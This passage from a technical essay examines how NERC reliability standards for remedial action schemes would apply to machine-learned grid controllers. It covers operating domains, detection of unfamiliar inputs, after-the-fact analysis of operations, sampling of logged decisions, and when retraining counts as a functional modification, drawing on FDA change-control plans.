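They write that a model's performance is "difficult to predict" on events unlike those in training. This is a serious problem for a scheme meant to handle unforeseen events. They see a learned scheme as a supplement to conventional schemes with written conditions, which they expect to remain necessary. The more recent *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) has the same general aim. It trains a classifier on the grid's responses to one family of attacks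 and uses it to shed load, but a new kind of attack could still look different.

A classifier is much easier to accept if it only arms the scheme and a written trigger must still follow before the scheme acts. With false alarms in 3.3% of periods and one line failure a year, the two would coincide about once in 30 years. However, the scheme could no longer respond to an attack that opens no line. That limitation is worth accepting for the eight-unit plant but may not be for a scheme meant to stop attacks.

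### What an operating domain adds

Arming conditions define when the grid needs a controller, which for a learned controller is a separate matter from when there is good evidence that it works. Aviation addresses the latter with the operational design domain, EASA's term for the conditions under which a learned component is designed to work. As part of learning assurance, the applicant has to define the domain's parameters, and the aircraft system should monitor whether the inputs stay within the domain.

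For the plant's network, the domain might cover flows between 500 and 800 MW, at least six units available, regional demand between two stated values, and voltage within 5% of normal. Suppose the plant is sending out 780 MW and the voltage is 8% low, which is outside the domain. If line A fails, the flow must still be reduced, but the owner has no evidence about what the network would do, so the conventional scheme should take over. On an aircraft, a pilot can often take control when a learned component leaves its domain, but a person at a power plant may not have time to respond.

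The check should use conditions before the event, because a line failure changes many measurements at once. A check that ran afterwards might declare the situation unfamiliar and disable the network when it was needed. Jim Bridger's practice of planning each response in advance would suit a check made before the event well. The operators' display could then show whether the network or the conventional scheme will respond to the next failure.

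### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs fail

The simplest detector compares each measurement with the range it had in training. With 200 measurements this produces a lot of false alarms. If each one strays outside its range in only 0.1% of ordinary moments, and they do so independently, at least one is outside in

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

of moments. Real measurements tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower. The owner can widen the ranges to reduce the alarms, but then more unfamiliar conditions pass as familiar.

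A range check also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The alternative is to measure how far the whole present state is from the nearest training case. This catches more, but someone has to choose the distance at which a state counts as unfamiliar, and if the distance covers 200 measurements, ones that hardly matter may dominate it.

Nobody appears to have published how often such detectors fail on a learned grid controller. The closest evidence probably comes from the HARMONIE classifier, whose task was easier because its training data included examples of the disturbances it had to find. A detector of unfamiliar inputs has to recognise things for which there are no examples. An owner also cannot measure its miss rate by drawing 30,000 random unfamiliar cases, because nobody knows what population to draw them from.

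A coordinator can still ask for a partial test. For example, the owner could train a copy of the network and its detector without any cases in which two units are out for repair, then count how many of those cases the detector flags. If it flags 950 out of 1,000, it misses 5% of that kind of unfamiliar condition. Repeating the test with other omissions gives a range of miss rates. The owner should report the highest, because the average depends on which omissions the owner tried.

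A detector that works well may also show that the controller is of limited use. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (2026) studies a stability screen that can decline to answer, and finds that the coverage of its case archive limits the screen more than its accuracy does when it answers. A learned controller could have the same problem. If the plant's network is excellent within its domain but the domain covers only half of the armed hours, the conventional scheme is still needed for the other half.

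### When the grid changes and the measurements do not

NERC gives an example of a change that a domain based on measurements can miss. A power plant has two lines, and a new customer later connects partway along one of them, which effectively leaves three lines to monitor.

Suppose this happens to line B at the eight-unit plant, and the new customer is a town that uses 100 MW. The plant is sending out 700 MW when the section of line B beyond the town fails. Line B now carries only the town's 100 MW, and line A carries the other 600 MW, which is 100 MW too much. The breaker at the plant's end of line B is still closed, so the network's inputs show both lines in service.

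Each of these values occurred in training. Line A carried 600 MW after simulated failures of line B, and line B carried 100 MW on quiet nights. A range check therefore finds nothing wrong, although a detector that checked the combination might. The written trigger also fails, because neither of the two signals it monitors has changed. But an engineer who compares "line A or B opens" with a map of the new connection can see that the trigger omits a line, whereas nobody can see such an omission in the network's weights.

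Other changes are invisible to any detector that reads only the measurements. The grid's next state depends on

next state = f(x, u, θ),

where x is the measurements, u the controller's action and θ everything about the grid that nobody measures in real time, such as relay settings. If a neighbouring company resets a relay so that its line disconnects at 110% of its rating instead of 130%, θ changes and x does not. The detector would see a perfectly familiar state, and the network's usual action could now start a cascade.

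It can be equally hard to tell from a controller's inputs which event it has to handle. In *Explainable machine learning for real time frequency stability assessment*, Papadopoulos, Kilembe and colleagues (2026) use the grid's current or expected condition to predict the lowest frequency after a disturbance. Each prediction applies only to the disturbance used in training. If a different power station fails, the prediction no longer applies, even though the inputs before the event look the same.

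These differences between training and service are common. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) warns that grid layouts, operating points and contingencies in service may differ greatly from those used to train a learned stability assessor. Jia and colleagues note that few studies have examined how changes in layout affect stability predictions.

The operating domain should therefore include a list of facts about the grid as well as ranges of measurements. For the plant, the list would cover the lines and their connections, their ratings, nearby relay settings, the other schemes in the area and the simulator model of them all. When anyone changes an item on the list, the learned controller should hand over to the conventional scheme until an engineer has checked the effect. Companies already share much of this information for planning studies,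 but somebody would have to link it to the controller's permission to act.

### Does arming remove the reason for learning?

An owner might object that these restrictions defeat the purpose of using a learned controller. Conventional schemes are based on a few typical conditions, and Zhao and colleagues argue that they can be too conservative, or even useless in extreme cases, as wind and solar power make the grid more variable. If engineers have to write down when a learned controller may act, it can act only in situations they have already thought of.

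The objection is partly right. A fixed arming level of 500 MW would keep the plant's network idle at 480 MW on a hot day when line B can safely carry only 450 MW. A network that received the temperature might have learned to act. A learned arming level would solve this problem, but only because someone thought to include temperature among its inputs.

However, learned controllers keep much of their measured benefit when they act only on a written trigger. The network at the eight-unit plant can still trip less generation than the table would, and Zhao and colleagues obtained all their improvement after a fixed event. Arming mainly stops a controller from responding to events that nobody foresaw. The evidence that learned controllers respond well to such events is weak, and the HARMONIE team, which most wanted that ability, was careful not to promise it.

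Restrictions of this kind can even improve performance. The do-nothing rule helped the topology controllers that Marchesini and colleagues tested because those controllers had been doing harm by switching when nothing was wrong. A better controller would presumably gain less from the rule.

The objection is strongest for controllers that regulate voltage or frequency continuously, because they cannot wait for an emergency to act. Their owners would have to rely on limits on total movement, an operating domain and much more testing. Owners of controllers that trip or switch equipment can start with narrow arming conditions. Outside those conditions, the controller would compute its choices but not carry them out. If those choices hold up in simulation over a year or two, the coordinator has a reason to widen the conditions.

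## Can every operation of a learned controller be analysed afterwards?

Once a scheme is in service, Requirement R5 of PRC-012-2 obliges its owner to study what it does. The owner has 120 days after each operation, or after each failure to operate when expected, to answer four questions:

- Did events or conditions on the grid properly trigger the scheme?
- Did the scheme respond as designed?
- Did it solve the problem it was there to solve?
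- Did the grid respond in any unintended or harmful way?

The owner and the reliability coordinator can agree on a different deadline, but the owner must address every question. Leaving out one is a high-severity violation, and leaving out two is a severe one.

If the answers reveal a deficiency, the owner reports it to the coordinator. Under R6, the owner then has six months to submit a corrective action plan, which is a list of repairs with a timetable. R7 requires the owner to carry out the plan and to tell the coordinator when it changes and when it is complete. Until then the coordinator may restrict how the grid operates, which, as NERC points out, gives the owner a reason to hurry. If the answers reveal nothing wrong, the owner only has to keep the record. (Levitt and colleagues describe a duty to report on every operation, but the standard requires a report only when there is a deficiency.)

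### A real operation, replayed

Late on 16 May 2014, a 500-kilovolt line in the Pacific Northwest tripped while its twin was out of service for construction. The region's main remedial action scheme tripped 2,563 MW of generation at five plants. It also switched in the Chief Joseph braking resistor for about half a second to absorb energy that would otherwise have sped up generators. About two seconds later, a separate scheme at Kemano, a power plant linked to the British Columbia grid, tripped a 110 MW unit. The frequency fell to 59.72 Hz, and no customers lost supply.

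WECC's *Model Validation Report for May 16, 2014 RAS Event* (2014) appeared 88 days after the event. Engineers reconstructed the state of the grid just before the event, simulated the sequence and compared the result with recordings. The simulated frequency matched quite well, so they reran the simulation without some of the actions. They found that the grid may not have needed the Kemano trip or the braking resistor, and that the resistor had made the power swing at Kemano larger. The main scheme had worked as designed, yet one of its actions may have helped set off another scheme.

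The same comparison works for any automatic action:

| Grid with the action | Grid without the action | What the replay indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Within limits | Outside limits | The action worked |
| Within limits | Within limits | The action was unnecessary |
| Outside limits | Within limits | The action did harm |
| Outside limits | Outside limits | The action was too weak, or nothing could have helped |

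An engineer can fill in this table without knowing why the controller acted, so the questions about effectiveness and side effects also apply to a learned controller. The owner of the eight-unit plant could also replay a line failure with the old scheme's action to see whether the learned controller did better than the old scheme would have.

Replay depends heavily on the model, though. WECC's engineers had no dynamic models for several hundred megawatts of wind generation. Generators at two dams went unstable in the simulation because the software lacked one of their control functions. The engineers also had no model of the Kemano scheme, so they could only insert its trip at the recorded time. A learned controller is easier to include because it is software and can run inside the simulation.

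WECC could not say whether tripping less than 2,563 MW would have been enough. The scheme has to cope with the worst kind of short circuit, and that night's fault was mild, so an answer would have required a full set of planning studies. The same problem arises with a learned controller built to trip as little as possible. If it trips 140 MW where the table would have tripped 200 MW, a replay of that one event will make the controller look better, although the other 60 MW could have helped if a breaker had stuck.

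### What is left of "as designed"

For a conventional scheme, the owner compares the action with the table. If the table calls for tripping two units at a flow of 640 MW and the scheme tripped three, something is wrong. For the network, the owner can only feed the logged measurements to a copy of the same version and check that it produces the same output. As in the functional test, a match shows that the network ran correctly, not that its decision was good.

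Even this check needs a log of all 200 measurements as the network received them, including any wrong ones, along with the network's version and output. For a controller that searches through simulated futures, like the one Zetto and colleagues trained, the log may also need to include the random numbers it used. Rounding differences between two processors can change a decision that was close to a tie. A year of readings taken every second comes to about 25 gigabytes at four bytes per measurement, so storage is not an obstacle.

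Without such records, misoperations of ordinary protection systems can go unexplained. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) covers 214 misoperations in the western grid. Owners traced most of them to a cause, and 41% resulted from incorrect settings. Twelve remained unexplained, and half of those involved electromechanical relays, which record nothing. Unexplained cases are mostly trips that occurred without a fault, because the recorders may then not be triggered to save data. WECC notes that an owner who doesn't know the cause can't take effective corrective action. A learned controller should therefore log continuously, not only when it acts.

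The owner can still partly answer whether the controller operated "as designed" by checking its action against any limits the coordinator approved. Acting while unarmed, outside its operating domain or beyond its authority limit is a deficiency even if the grid was not harmed.

If the controller has a written trigger, engineers check whether it triggered correctly by confirming that line A really opened, as they would for any scheme. If it has no written trigger, they can only ask whether the grid needed the action, which the replay already covers.

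### Failures that nobody notices

In August 2017, a scheme failed to act because of a mistake during maintenance. NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018) explains that a field worker set an auxiliary relay on Line A, a 500-kilovolt line, to the wrong position. The relay indicated that a closed switch was open, so the scheme could not detect the loss of Line A. The owner received no indication of this. Around midday the flow rose, and protection that should have been inactive tripped Line A. The scheme was correctly armed to trip Line B and other equipment, but Line B stayed in service until its overvoltage protection tripped it 58 seconds later. A large part of the owner's system separated from the rest of the grid, and customers lost power.

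Investigators could tell this was a failure because the scheme was designed to trip Line B when Line A was lost. They traced the cause to one relay position, which the owner corrected. The owner also agreed to explore adding an alarm to monitor the scheme's ability to detect critical contingencies.

It is unclear what "when expected" means for a learned controller without a written trigger. Suppose a topology controller does nothing for an hour while a line runs 5% above its rating, and then demand falls. No relay operates, and nobody learns that one switching action would have removed the overload.

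The owner can instead define failures by their outcome, for example by counting any line above its rating for more than five minutes as a possible failure to operate. A computer would then replay that moment with each action the controller was allowed to take. With 50 possible switching actions, trying all of them at every five-minute step of a year takes about 5.3 million simulations. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports about 12 milliseconds for one such calculation on a 300-bus grid. At that speed, a single processor would finish the whole year in under 18 hours.

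This search finds only steady overloads that a permitted action could have relieved. Its results can also be unfair to the controller, since an action may look obvious only because the engineer knows how demand changed afterwards. The replay should assess each decision using only the information available to the controller at the time.

### Too many operations to study

A conventional scheme may act only a few times a year. The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA) paper *Talking Points on RAS Arming and Ability to Schedule Generator Interconnection Projects* (2008) explains that dispatchers arm generators frequently but that the outages that would trip them are very unlikely. One BPA scheme was armed 47.1% of the time over three years, according to BPA's *System News & Studies*. R5 applies only to the rare operations, not to the hours when a scheme is armed but doesn't act.

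A topology controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, or about 26,000 a quarter. By comparison, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 1,223 protection operations across the entire western grid in one quarter, of which 53 were misoperations. Even if the controller leaves the grid alone 98% of the time, it switches something about 2,100 times a year. If each operation took an engineer two days to analyse, the owner would need about 19 full-time engineers to analyse them all.

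The deadlines are also too long for such a controller. It makes 34,560 decisions in 120 days. If the owner then takes six months to write a corrective action plan, the total will reach about 87,000 before the owner has to say how to fix the first bad decision.

R5 covers every operation and has no provision for sampling. However, NERC also states that the standard does not prescribe particular compliance methods, so a coordinator might accept an automated replay as the analysis of a routine action. There is a precedent for a quick first look. An older western standard, PRC-004-WECC-2, required system operators to review every operation of the region's major schemes for apparent misoperations, as WECC set out. For a learned controller, a computer could do this first review, and the rules might be as follows:

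1. Engineers study every large action. This includes any that trips generation or load, and any that moves another scheme's arming quantity across its arming level.
2. They also study every action that a runtime check blocked or an operator reversed.
3. A computer replays all the other decisions, including decisions to do nothing, and flags overloads and missed actions.
4. Engineers study a random sample of the decisions that the computer did not flag.

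Blocked actions never reach the grid, so they would probably not count as operations under R5, but they are still some of the best evidence of where a policy goes wrong.

After any harmful action by the learned controller, the owner should hand control to the conventional scheme the same day and leave that scheme in control until the engineers have finished their analysis.

### What 300 clean cases show

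Suppose the engineers study 300 decisions chosen at random from the year and find no mistakes. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the year's decisions were bad, because the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean cases is about 3/n. But 1% of the year's decisions is about 1,050. If only ten were bad, a sample of 300 would have a 2.8% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the engineers would have to study about 27,000 decisions.

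The sample is therefore good for finding common faults but nearly useless for rare ones, so the large and blocked actions need separate treatment. Heavily loaded hours also need their own sample, as they do in tests before approval. If they make up a tenth of the year, only about 30 of the 300 decisions will come from them, and 30 clean cases show only that the failure rate in those hours is below about 10%.

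Sampling a log avoids one difficulty of testing before approval, which is that successive time steps are not independent cases. A year's log is a fixed list of decisions, so a random sample from it gives a valid limit for that list, however closely the entries are related. The limit is not guaranteed to hold for the following year.

The coordinator should draw the sample, and only after the owner has locked the log. The coordinator also needs the results that show no failure, which R5 lets the owner withhold, because it can't calculate a failure rate from the failures alone.

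### Auditing what a quick check skips

A decision can look harmless in a replay and still leave the grid exposed to the next line failure. Finding such decisions requires simulating the loss of each line in turn. On the 300-bus grid, simulating all of the about 268 line losses takes roughly three seconds. At one decision every five minutes, checking a year of decisions would take about 90 hours on one processor. That is acceptable for an analysis afterwards, but real grids can be much larger, and a check that runs before each action has less time.

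Manoharan, of the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, proposes a way to skip some of these simulations. A fast linear estimate first scores every contingency by how badly it might overload a line. The computer then runs the full calculation on a random sample of contingencies, chosen regardless of score. It raises a cut-off step by step from the lowest scores, as long as the sample shows, with the chosen confidence, that the share of overloads below the cut-off is within a set limit. It stops at the first step that fails this test. The computer then runs the full calculation on every contingency above the cut-off and skips the unsampled ones below it.

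The quality of the fast estimate affects only how much work the method saves. If the estimate is poor, the sample includes overloads with low scores, so the cut-off stays low and the computer checks more contingencies. With a budget of 15% and 90% confidence, the method saved between 29% and 75% of the full calculations on three test grids. The table compares it with simpler methods on the largest grid, which has 1,354 buses, under conditions unlike the historical ones.

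| How the computer chose what to skip | Share of skipped contingencies that caused an overload |
|---|---|
| Fast estimate alone | 33.5% |
| Fast estimate with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% |
| Cut-off based on historical data | 67.1% |
| Checking only the worst scores, with as many calculations as the audit | 6.8% |
| Random audit | 1.1% |

The historical cut-off did worst, which suggests that a check tuned on last year's records may be unreliable once a new controller runs the grid differently. Manoharan tested this on the 300-bus grid by replacing an ordinary dispatch rule with a program that minimises cost and ignores contingencies. The share of contingencies that caused overloads rose from 30% to 61%. A cut-off based on the old rule exceeded the 15% budget, at 16.6%. The audited method stayed within it, at 4.3%, but saved only about 16% of the calculations.

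A 15% budget is very loose for a grid that is supposed to survive the loss of any single line. When Manoharan tightened it to 1%, the two smaller grids needed every calculation, so the method saved nothing. The 90% confidence applies to each decision separately, so the guarantee would allow the controller to exceed the budget in about 10,500 decisions a year. The tests found no breach in almost 396,000 single-decision trials, but they covered only line overloads, and the cost-minimising program was not a trained policy.

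The method samples contingencies at one moment, whereas an owner complying with R5 would need to sample decisions over a year, but the design should transfer. The automated replay would score each decision, engineers would study a random sample, and their findings would determine which scores mean a decision can safely go unstudied. Manoharan did not test this version. It would also depend on the engineers' verdicts, which are less reliable than a power-flow calculation.

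### What an explanation adds

Suppose the plant's network trips three units at 640 MW when two would have been enough. Explanation methods estimate how much each measurement contributed to that output. The simplest is to set one measurement back to its normal value, run the network again and see whether the output changes.

Suppose the network trips the third unit only when the voltage is low and the flow from the neighbouring area is high. Restoring either measurement to normal prevents the extra trip, so this method attributes the whole trip to each of them. Another common approach averages over the order in which the measurements return to normal, and it attributes half the trip to each. Both results describe the network correctly, but engineers need a simulation to determine whether low voltage and high flow together are a good reason to trip a third unit.

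An explanation is most useful when an input was wrong. If the extra trip disappears when an engineer corrects a stuck voltage reading, the owner knows which sensor to repair, and the corrective action plan can be much like one for a conventional scheme. If all the inputs were right, the fault is in the neural network.

### Correcting one mistake without causing another

Retraining can spoil decisions that a network used to get right, because many decisions share the same internal nodes. Take a node with the output

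h = max(0, flow − 610) / 100,

and suppose that after a line failure the network always trips one unit, adds a second when h exceeds 0.1 and adds a third when h exceeds 0.9. The second unit then trips above 620 MW and the third above 700 MW. The table requires 600 and 700 MW, so a line failure at 615 MW leaves 515 MW on the surviving line.

Retraining changes the 610 to 590, and the second unit now trips above 600 MW, as it should. But the third unit now trips above 680 MW instead of 700 MW, so if a line fails at 690 MW, the grid loses 100 MW more than it would have under the table. Here an engineer can see that the 0.9 must also become 1.1. In the plant's full network, nobody can see which other decisions a change will affect.

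The owner can at least measure how widely the change affects the controller's actions by running the old and new networks on the same 90,000 test cases and listing those where the actions differ. If 0.5% differ, engineers have 450 cases to study. A verifier might also be able to prove that the two versions agree everywhere outside a stated region.

Because each retraining carries this risk, an owner should not retrain after every minor mistake. If the coordinator has accepted an error rate of one in 10,000, a controller that decides every five minutes will make about ten mistakes a year. Any harmful mistake should lead to a corrective action plan. The owner could count the minor ones and write a plan when there are more than the accepted rate would plausibly produce. If mistakes were independent, a controller with that rate would make 17 or more in only 4% of years. Mistakes will probably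 cluster, so 17 is only a rough threshold.

It is often safer to leave the network as it is and add a written rule outside it. For the fault at 615 MW, the rule could have the conventional scheme respond whenever the flow is between 600 and 620 MW. The rule changes nothing at other flows, and the owner could have it ready well before the six-month deadline, though it might need new approval. But it covers only the mistake as the engineers understood it. If the real cause was low voltage and the flow merely happened to be 615 MW, the network will make the same mistake again at 650 MW. Adding many such rules, say thirty, would also mean rebuilding much of the old table by hand.

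## When does retraining make it a new controller, and how often should it be re-evaluated?

A controller that performs well in its first year can become unsafe as the grid around it changes. Requirement R4 of PRC-012-2 addresses this by requiring the planning coordinator to re-evaluate each scheme at least once every five full calendar years. The coordinator must check that the scheme still solves its intended problem, that it does not interfere with other schemes or protection systems, and that a limited-impact scheme still qualifies as one. The coordinator also repeats the component-failure tests on schemes that are not limited-impact, and sends the results to the owner, the reliability coordinator and any affected planners.

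In NERC's example, a scheme that trips a block of customers may trip too much load after a few years because the customers' load has grown. The evaluation can find that the scheme is still effective, that it needs changes, or that the owner can retire it.

NERC took the five-year interval from similar requirements in other standards, not from a study of how fast grids change. A coordinator may evaluate a scheme sooner after a material change to the grid, but does not have to. Coyne's *Standards Subject to Future Enforcement* lists 1 January 2026 as the deadline for the first evaluation of schemes already in service when the standard took effect. New and modified schemes must be evaluated within five years of approval. The standard does not require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders may never learn how many schemes needed changes in the first round.

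### A third line at the plant

Suppose a grid company builds a third line, C, beside lines A and B at the eight-unit plant. Line C is also rated at 500 MW and takes an equal share of the flow, so at full output each line carries about 267 MW. The old scheme still measures only A and B. Their combined flow is 533 MW, so the scheme arms, and if line A fails it trips one unit. The trip is unnecessary because B and C would carry only 400 MW each with all eight units running.

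An engineer can work this out by hand because the table is based on a stated assumption that all the plant's output leaves over two lines. The planning coordinator could then recommend retiring the scheme or keeping it only for when one of the three lines is out for maintenance.

Nobody wrote down the neural network's assumptions. In its training, line B carried the plant's whole output whenever line A was open. Now line A can be open while the plant produces 800 MW and line B carries only 400 MW. The network never trained on that combination. It might trip three units or none, and the only way to find out is to run it in an updated simulation.

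The idea behind R4 therefore applies to learned controllers, but its five-year interval is too long for them. An engineer who hears about line C can quickly tell whether the scheme needs attention, whereas nobody can rule out a problem with the learned controller without testing it. A topology controller that decides every five minutes would make over 500,000 decisions in five years.

### How learned models cope with a changed grid

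The most direct evidence concerns models that predict the state of a grid, not controllers. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three such models, each trained on many grids or grid layouts, against a standard linear approximation that a useful model should beat.

Adding a line increased the error of GENCO, a model tuned on a 118-bus grid, more than removing one did. The error near the change rose by a factor of up to 20 after an addition and up to 5.5 after removals, though it stayed below the linear approximation's. Training on more than 10,000 solved cases did not reduce the error on the changed grid any further, and with 250,000 cases that error was still more than ten times the error on the original grid.

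Jolotia and Pareek offer a mathematical reason. In the linear approximation, a matrix B₀ describes how strongly the intact grid's buses connect. Adding a line gives

B₊ = B₀ + b·aaᵀ, with b > 0,

where b is the strength of the new line and a marks its two ends. An outage subtracts a term of the same form. Training data built from outages therefore contain only the original grid and weaker ones, and no average of those can produce a stronger one. At the plant, training covered one or two lines, and line C makes three. This reasoning is only indicative for a real grid, which is not linear.

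Some of the failures came without warning. A second model, LUMINA, does not take the lines' electrical properties as inputs, so its answer stayed the same when Jolotia and Pareek made 12 lines longer. It was five times as accurate as the linear approximation with the original lines, but its error was 1.8 times the approximation's when those lines were six times as long. The model's own consistency check showed the same figure throughout. A third model, GridSFM, had an error in generation cost that stayed at 1.1% when a short, heavily loaded line was added. An owner who tracked only cost would have missed that violations of nearby generators' reactive-power limits rose from 23% to 482% of their range.

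LUMINA also did poorly under heavier demand. It was trained on loads up to only 1% above the base level, and at 31% above, the highest load the test grid could supply, its error was 16 times the linear approximation's. GridSFM, trained on loads up to 20% above the base level, remained more accurate than the approximation up to that highest load. A large new data centre could likewise raise demand beyond a controller's training range.

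Other results are more encouraging. Malik moved his two-level controller from the 14-substation grid to an unfamiliar one without retraining, and it survived 190 of 200 steps on average. In *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026), a learned procedure for correcting voltages succeeded as often as before on six grids after one or two random lines opened, and lost one case in 30 on another. According to the paper, a random line in a large grid is almost always electrically far from the voltage problem, so these tests mainly show that distant outages do little harm. The tests did not include added lines.

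It may also help to give the network a map of the grid's connections as an input. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) does this for controllers of grid batteries, on the grounds that what they learn can then carry over to other layouts with little adjustment. Line C would then at least change the input to the plant's network. None of these studies follows a controller through a real change to its grid, so an owner cannot yet predict how much a given change will matter.

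### Re-evaluation after events

Learned controllers therefore need re-evaluation after certain events, with a fixed interval only as a backstop. The events should include a new or retired line, a new power plant or large load, and a change to a neighbouring scheme. These overlap with the facts listed in the controller's operating domain, and a change to any of those facts already transfers control to the conventional scheme. The re-evaluation would determine whether the learned controller can resume control.

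Something changes on a large grid almost every week, so the coordinator needs a way to decide which changes require a full evaluation. It could simulate each change and skip the full evaluation if none of the network's 200 measurements moves by more than, say, 2% in any of the listed contingencies. The voltage study supports skipping the evaluation for remote changes in this way.

The evaluation need not take long. At 12 milliseconds per simulation, the speed Manoharan reported for a 300-bus grid, the plant's 90,000 test cases would take 18 minutes. Detailed simulations of voltage and frequency take much longer, so the coordinator would run fewer of them. Even if nothing else triggers an evaluation, a yearly one would be reasonable, and it could coincide with the reliability coordinator's annual database update.

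Drift, a gradual change in the data or in the relationships a model learned, can happen without an event that anyone reports. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) measured it in forecasts of power output, where one baseline's error rose from 0.041 during warm-up to 0.142 in testing. The plant's owner could watch for drift by comparing the simulator's daily flow predictions with measured flows. If the average error doubled, the grid would no longer match the model used in training, and the coordinator should re-evaluate the controller. The owner should always compare the error with its value at approval, because a slow change looks harmless from one month to the next. This check works only for ordinary conditions, since a change such as a neighbour's new relay setting may have no visible effect until a line fails.

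### Are retrained weights settings or logic?

An evaluation that finds a problem will often lead the owner to retrain the network. Whether the result needs a new review depends on whether retraining is a functional modification. NERC counts any of these changes as one:

- a change to the grid conditions or contingencies that the scheme monitors
- a change to the actions it is designed to take
- a change to hardware beyond in-kind replacement
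- a change to logic beyond correcting existing errors
- a change to the level of redundancy

Adjusting a level is not a functional modification if nothing else changes, so lowering an arming level from 500 to 450 MW or raising a load-shedding threshold from 1,000 to 1,100 amps needs no new review. Replacing an old relay with a microprocessor relay is also exempt if the owner uses only the old relay's functions, but it is a functional modification if the owner uses the new relay to add logic.

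The plant's owner could argue that retraining changes only settings. The network still has 200 inputs, eight outputs and the same program. Its 119,304 weights are numbers, just as 500 and 450 are, and the dossier has an item for the "settings/parameters" that control a scheme. If the owner retrained the network to fix a known mistake, the exemption for correcting errors also seems to apply.

The argument for treating weights as logic is stronger. The reviewer has to confirm that a scheme's logic links the right actions to the right events, and in the network only the weights make that link. Lowering an arming level moves one boundary in a known direction, whereas retraining can move any of them, as when the correction for a fault at 615 MW also changed the response at 690 MW. The exemption for correcting errors makes sense for a table because an owner can correct its rows one at a time.

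The standard's purpose, to keep schemes from introducing unintentional or unacceptable risks, also supports this reading. Retraining a network can introduce unintentional risks because the owner does not know all the ways its behaviour has changed. NERC's relay example supports the reading too, since whether the replacement relay is exempt depends on what it does.

A sensible exception would cover changes meant to preserve behaviour, such as rounding the weights to fit a new processor. If the old and new versions choose the same action in all 90,000 test cases, the owner can be 95% confident that they differ in fewer than one in 30,000 similar cases. A coordinator could reasonably treat the new version as an in-kind replacement.

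Treating all other retraining as a functional modification delays updates. A review can take four months, so an owner who waits for each approval before starting on the next version can complete about three reviews a year. If the owner has found a fault, either the faulty version stays in control during the review or the conventional scheme takes over and the benefit of the learned controller is lost. Owners might also put off small corrections and combine them into one large change, which is harder to review.

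### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical software face the same difficulty, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them get some changes approved before they make them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how. The maker submits a plan along with the original device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without another application. The guidance is not binding, but a maker who departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts:

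1. A description of each planned change, specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

If a new version misses its pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the problem, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also wants each version compared with both the original and the one before it. Comparing it only with the one before could miss small losses that add up. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the last, the tenth could be ten points worse than the device the FDA authorised.

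In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, which closely resembles a remedial action scheme, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. In the terms used for schemes, the maker may improve security if dependability stays within a set margin. After one retraining, the software can also predict instability. The maker needs a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan did not include it or any way of testing it.

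In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a planned change but has to use a different standard for judging which answers are right, which also requires a new application. A grid owner who switched simulators halfway through a retraining would be in the same position.

### What experience with the plans shows

Most devices are still authorised without these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The current guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

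A completed update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors recognise a scarring disease of the lungs from scans, shows how a plan works in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for the software's maker, compared the second version with the first on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and gave three fewer false positives among the other 217. These differences are too small to show a real improvement, but the comparison only had to show that the new version was not much worse. When a patient's lung-capacity measurement is missing, the software uses the first version.

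The margin for "not much worse" was ten percentage points, which would be too wide to be useful for the plant. A network that fails in one case in 10,000 could get a thousand times worse and still pass. The plan also allowed a large change, since the second version has new inputs and an additional neural network. On the grid, new inputs would change the conditions that a scheme monitors, and a coordinator should review them in full.

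A doctor considers Fibresolve's output along with other evidence, but a grid controller may act before anyone can check its decision. Makers of medical devices can also monitor performance on many real patients, while the plant may have one line failure a year. However, the grid owner can use a simulator to produce as many test cases as necessary, within the limits of its accuracy.

### A change plan for the plant

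A coordinator could approve a plan for the plant's network together with the network itself. The plan should be narrower than the FDA allows, because the coordinator will have little real experience to correct it with. It might divide changes like this:

| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Retraining on an updated model of the same grid, with the same inputs and actions | Tests agreed in the plan |
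| Rounding the weights for a new processor | Tests agreed in the plan |
| A new input | Full review |
| A different reward or type of simulator | Full review |
| A higher authority limit or wider arming conditions | Full review |

Each version would be frozen and given a digital fingerprint, and only an approved version could send trip commands. Before approval, it would go through regression tests, which look for cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Comparing total failures can hide these cases. Suppose the old network fails in 40 of the same 100,000 cases in which the new one fails in 35. If only 15 failures are common to both, the new network fails in 20 cases that the old one handled correctly, and engineers should study all 20. The coordinator should also draw fresh test cases for each version, as it would after a failed test.

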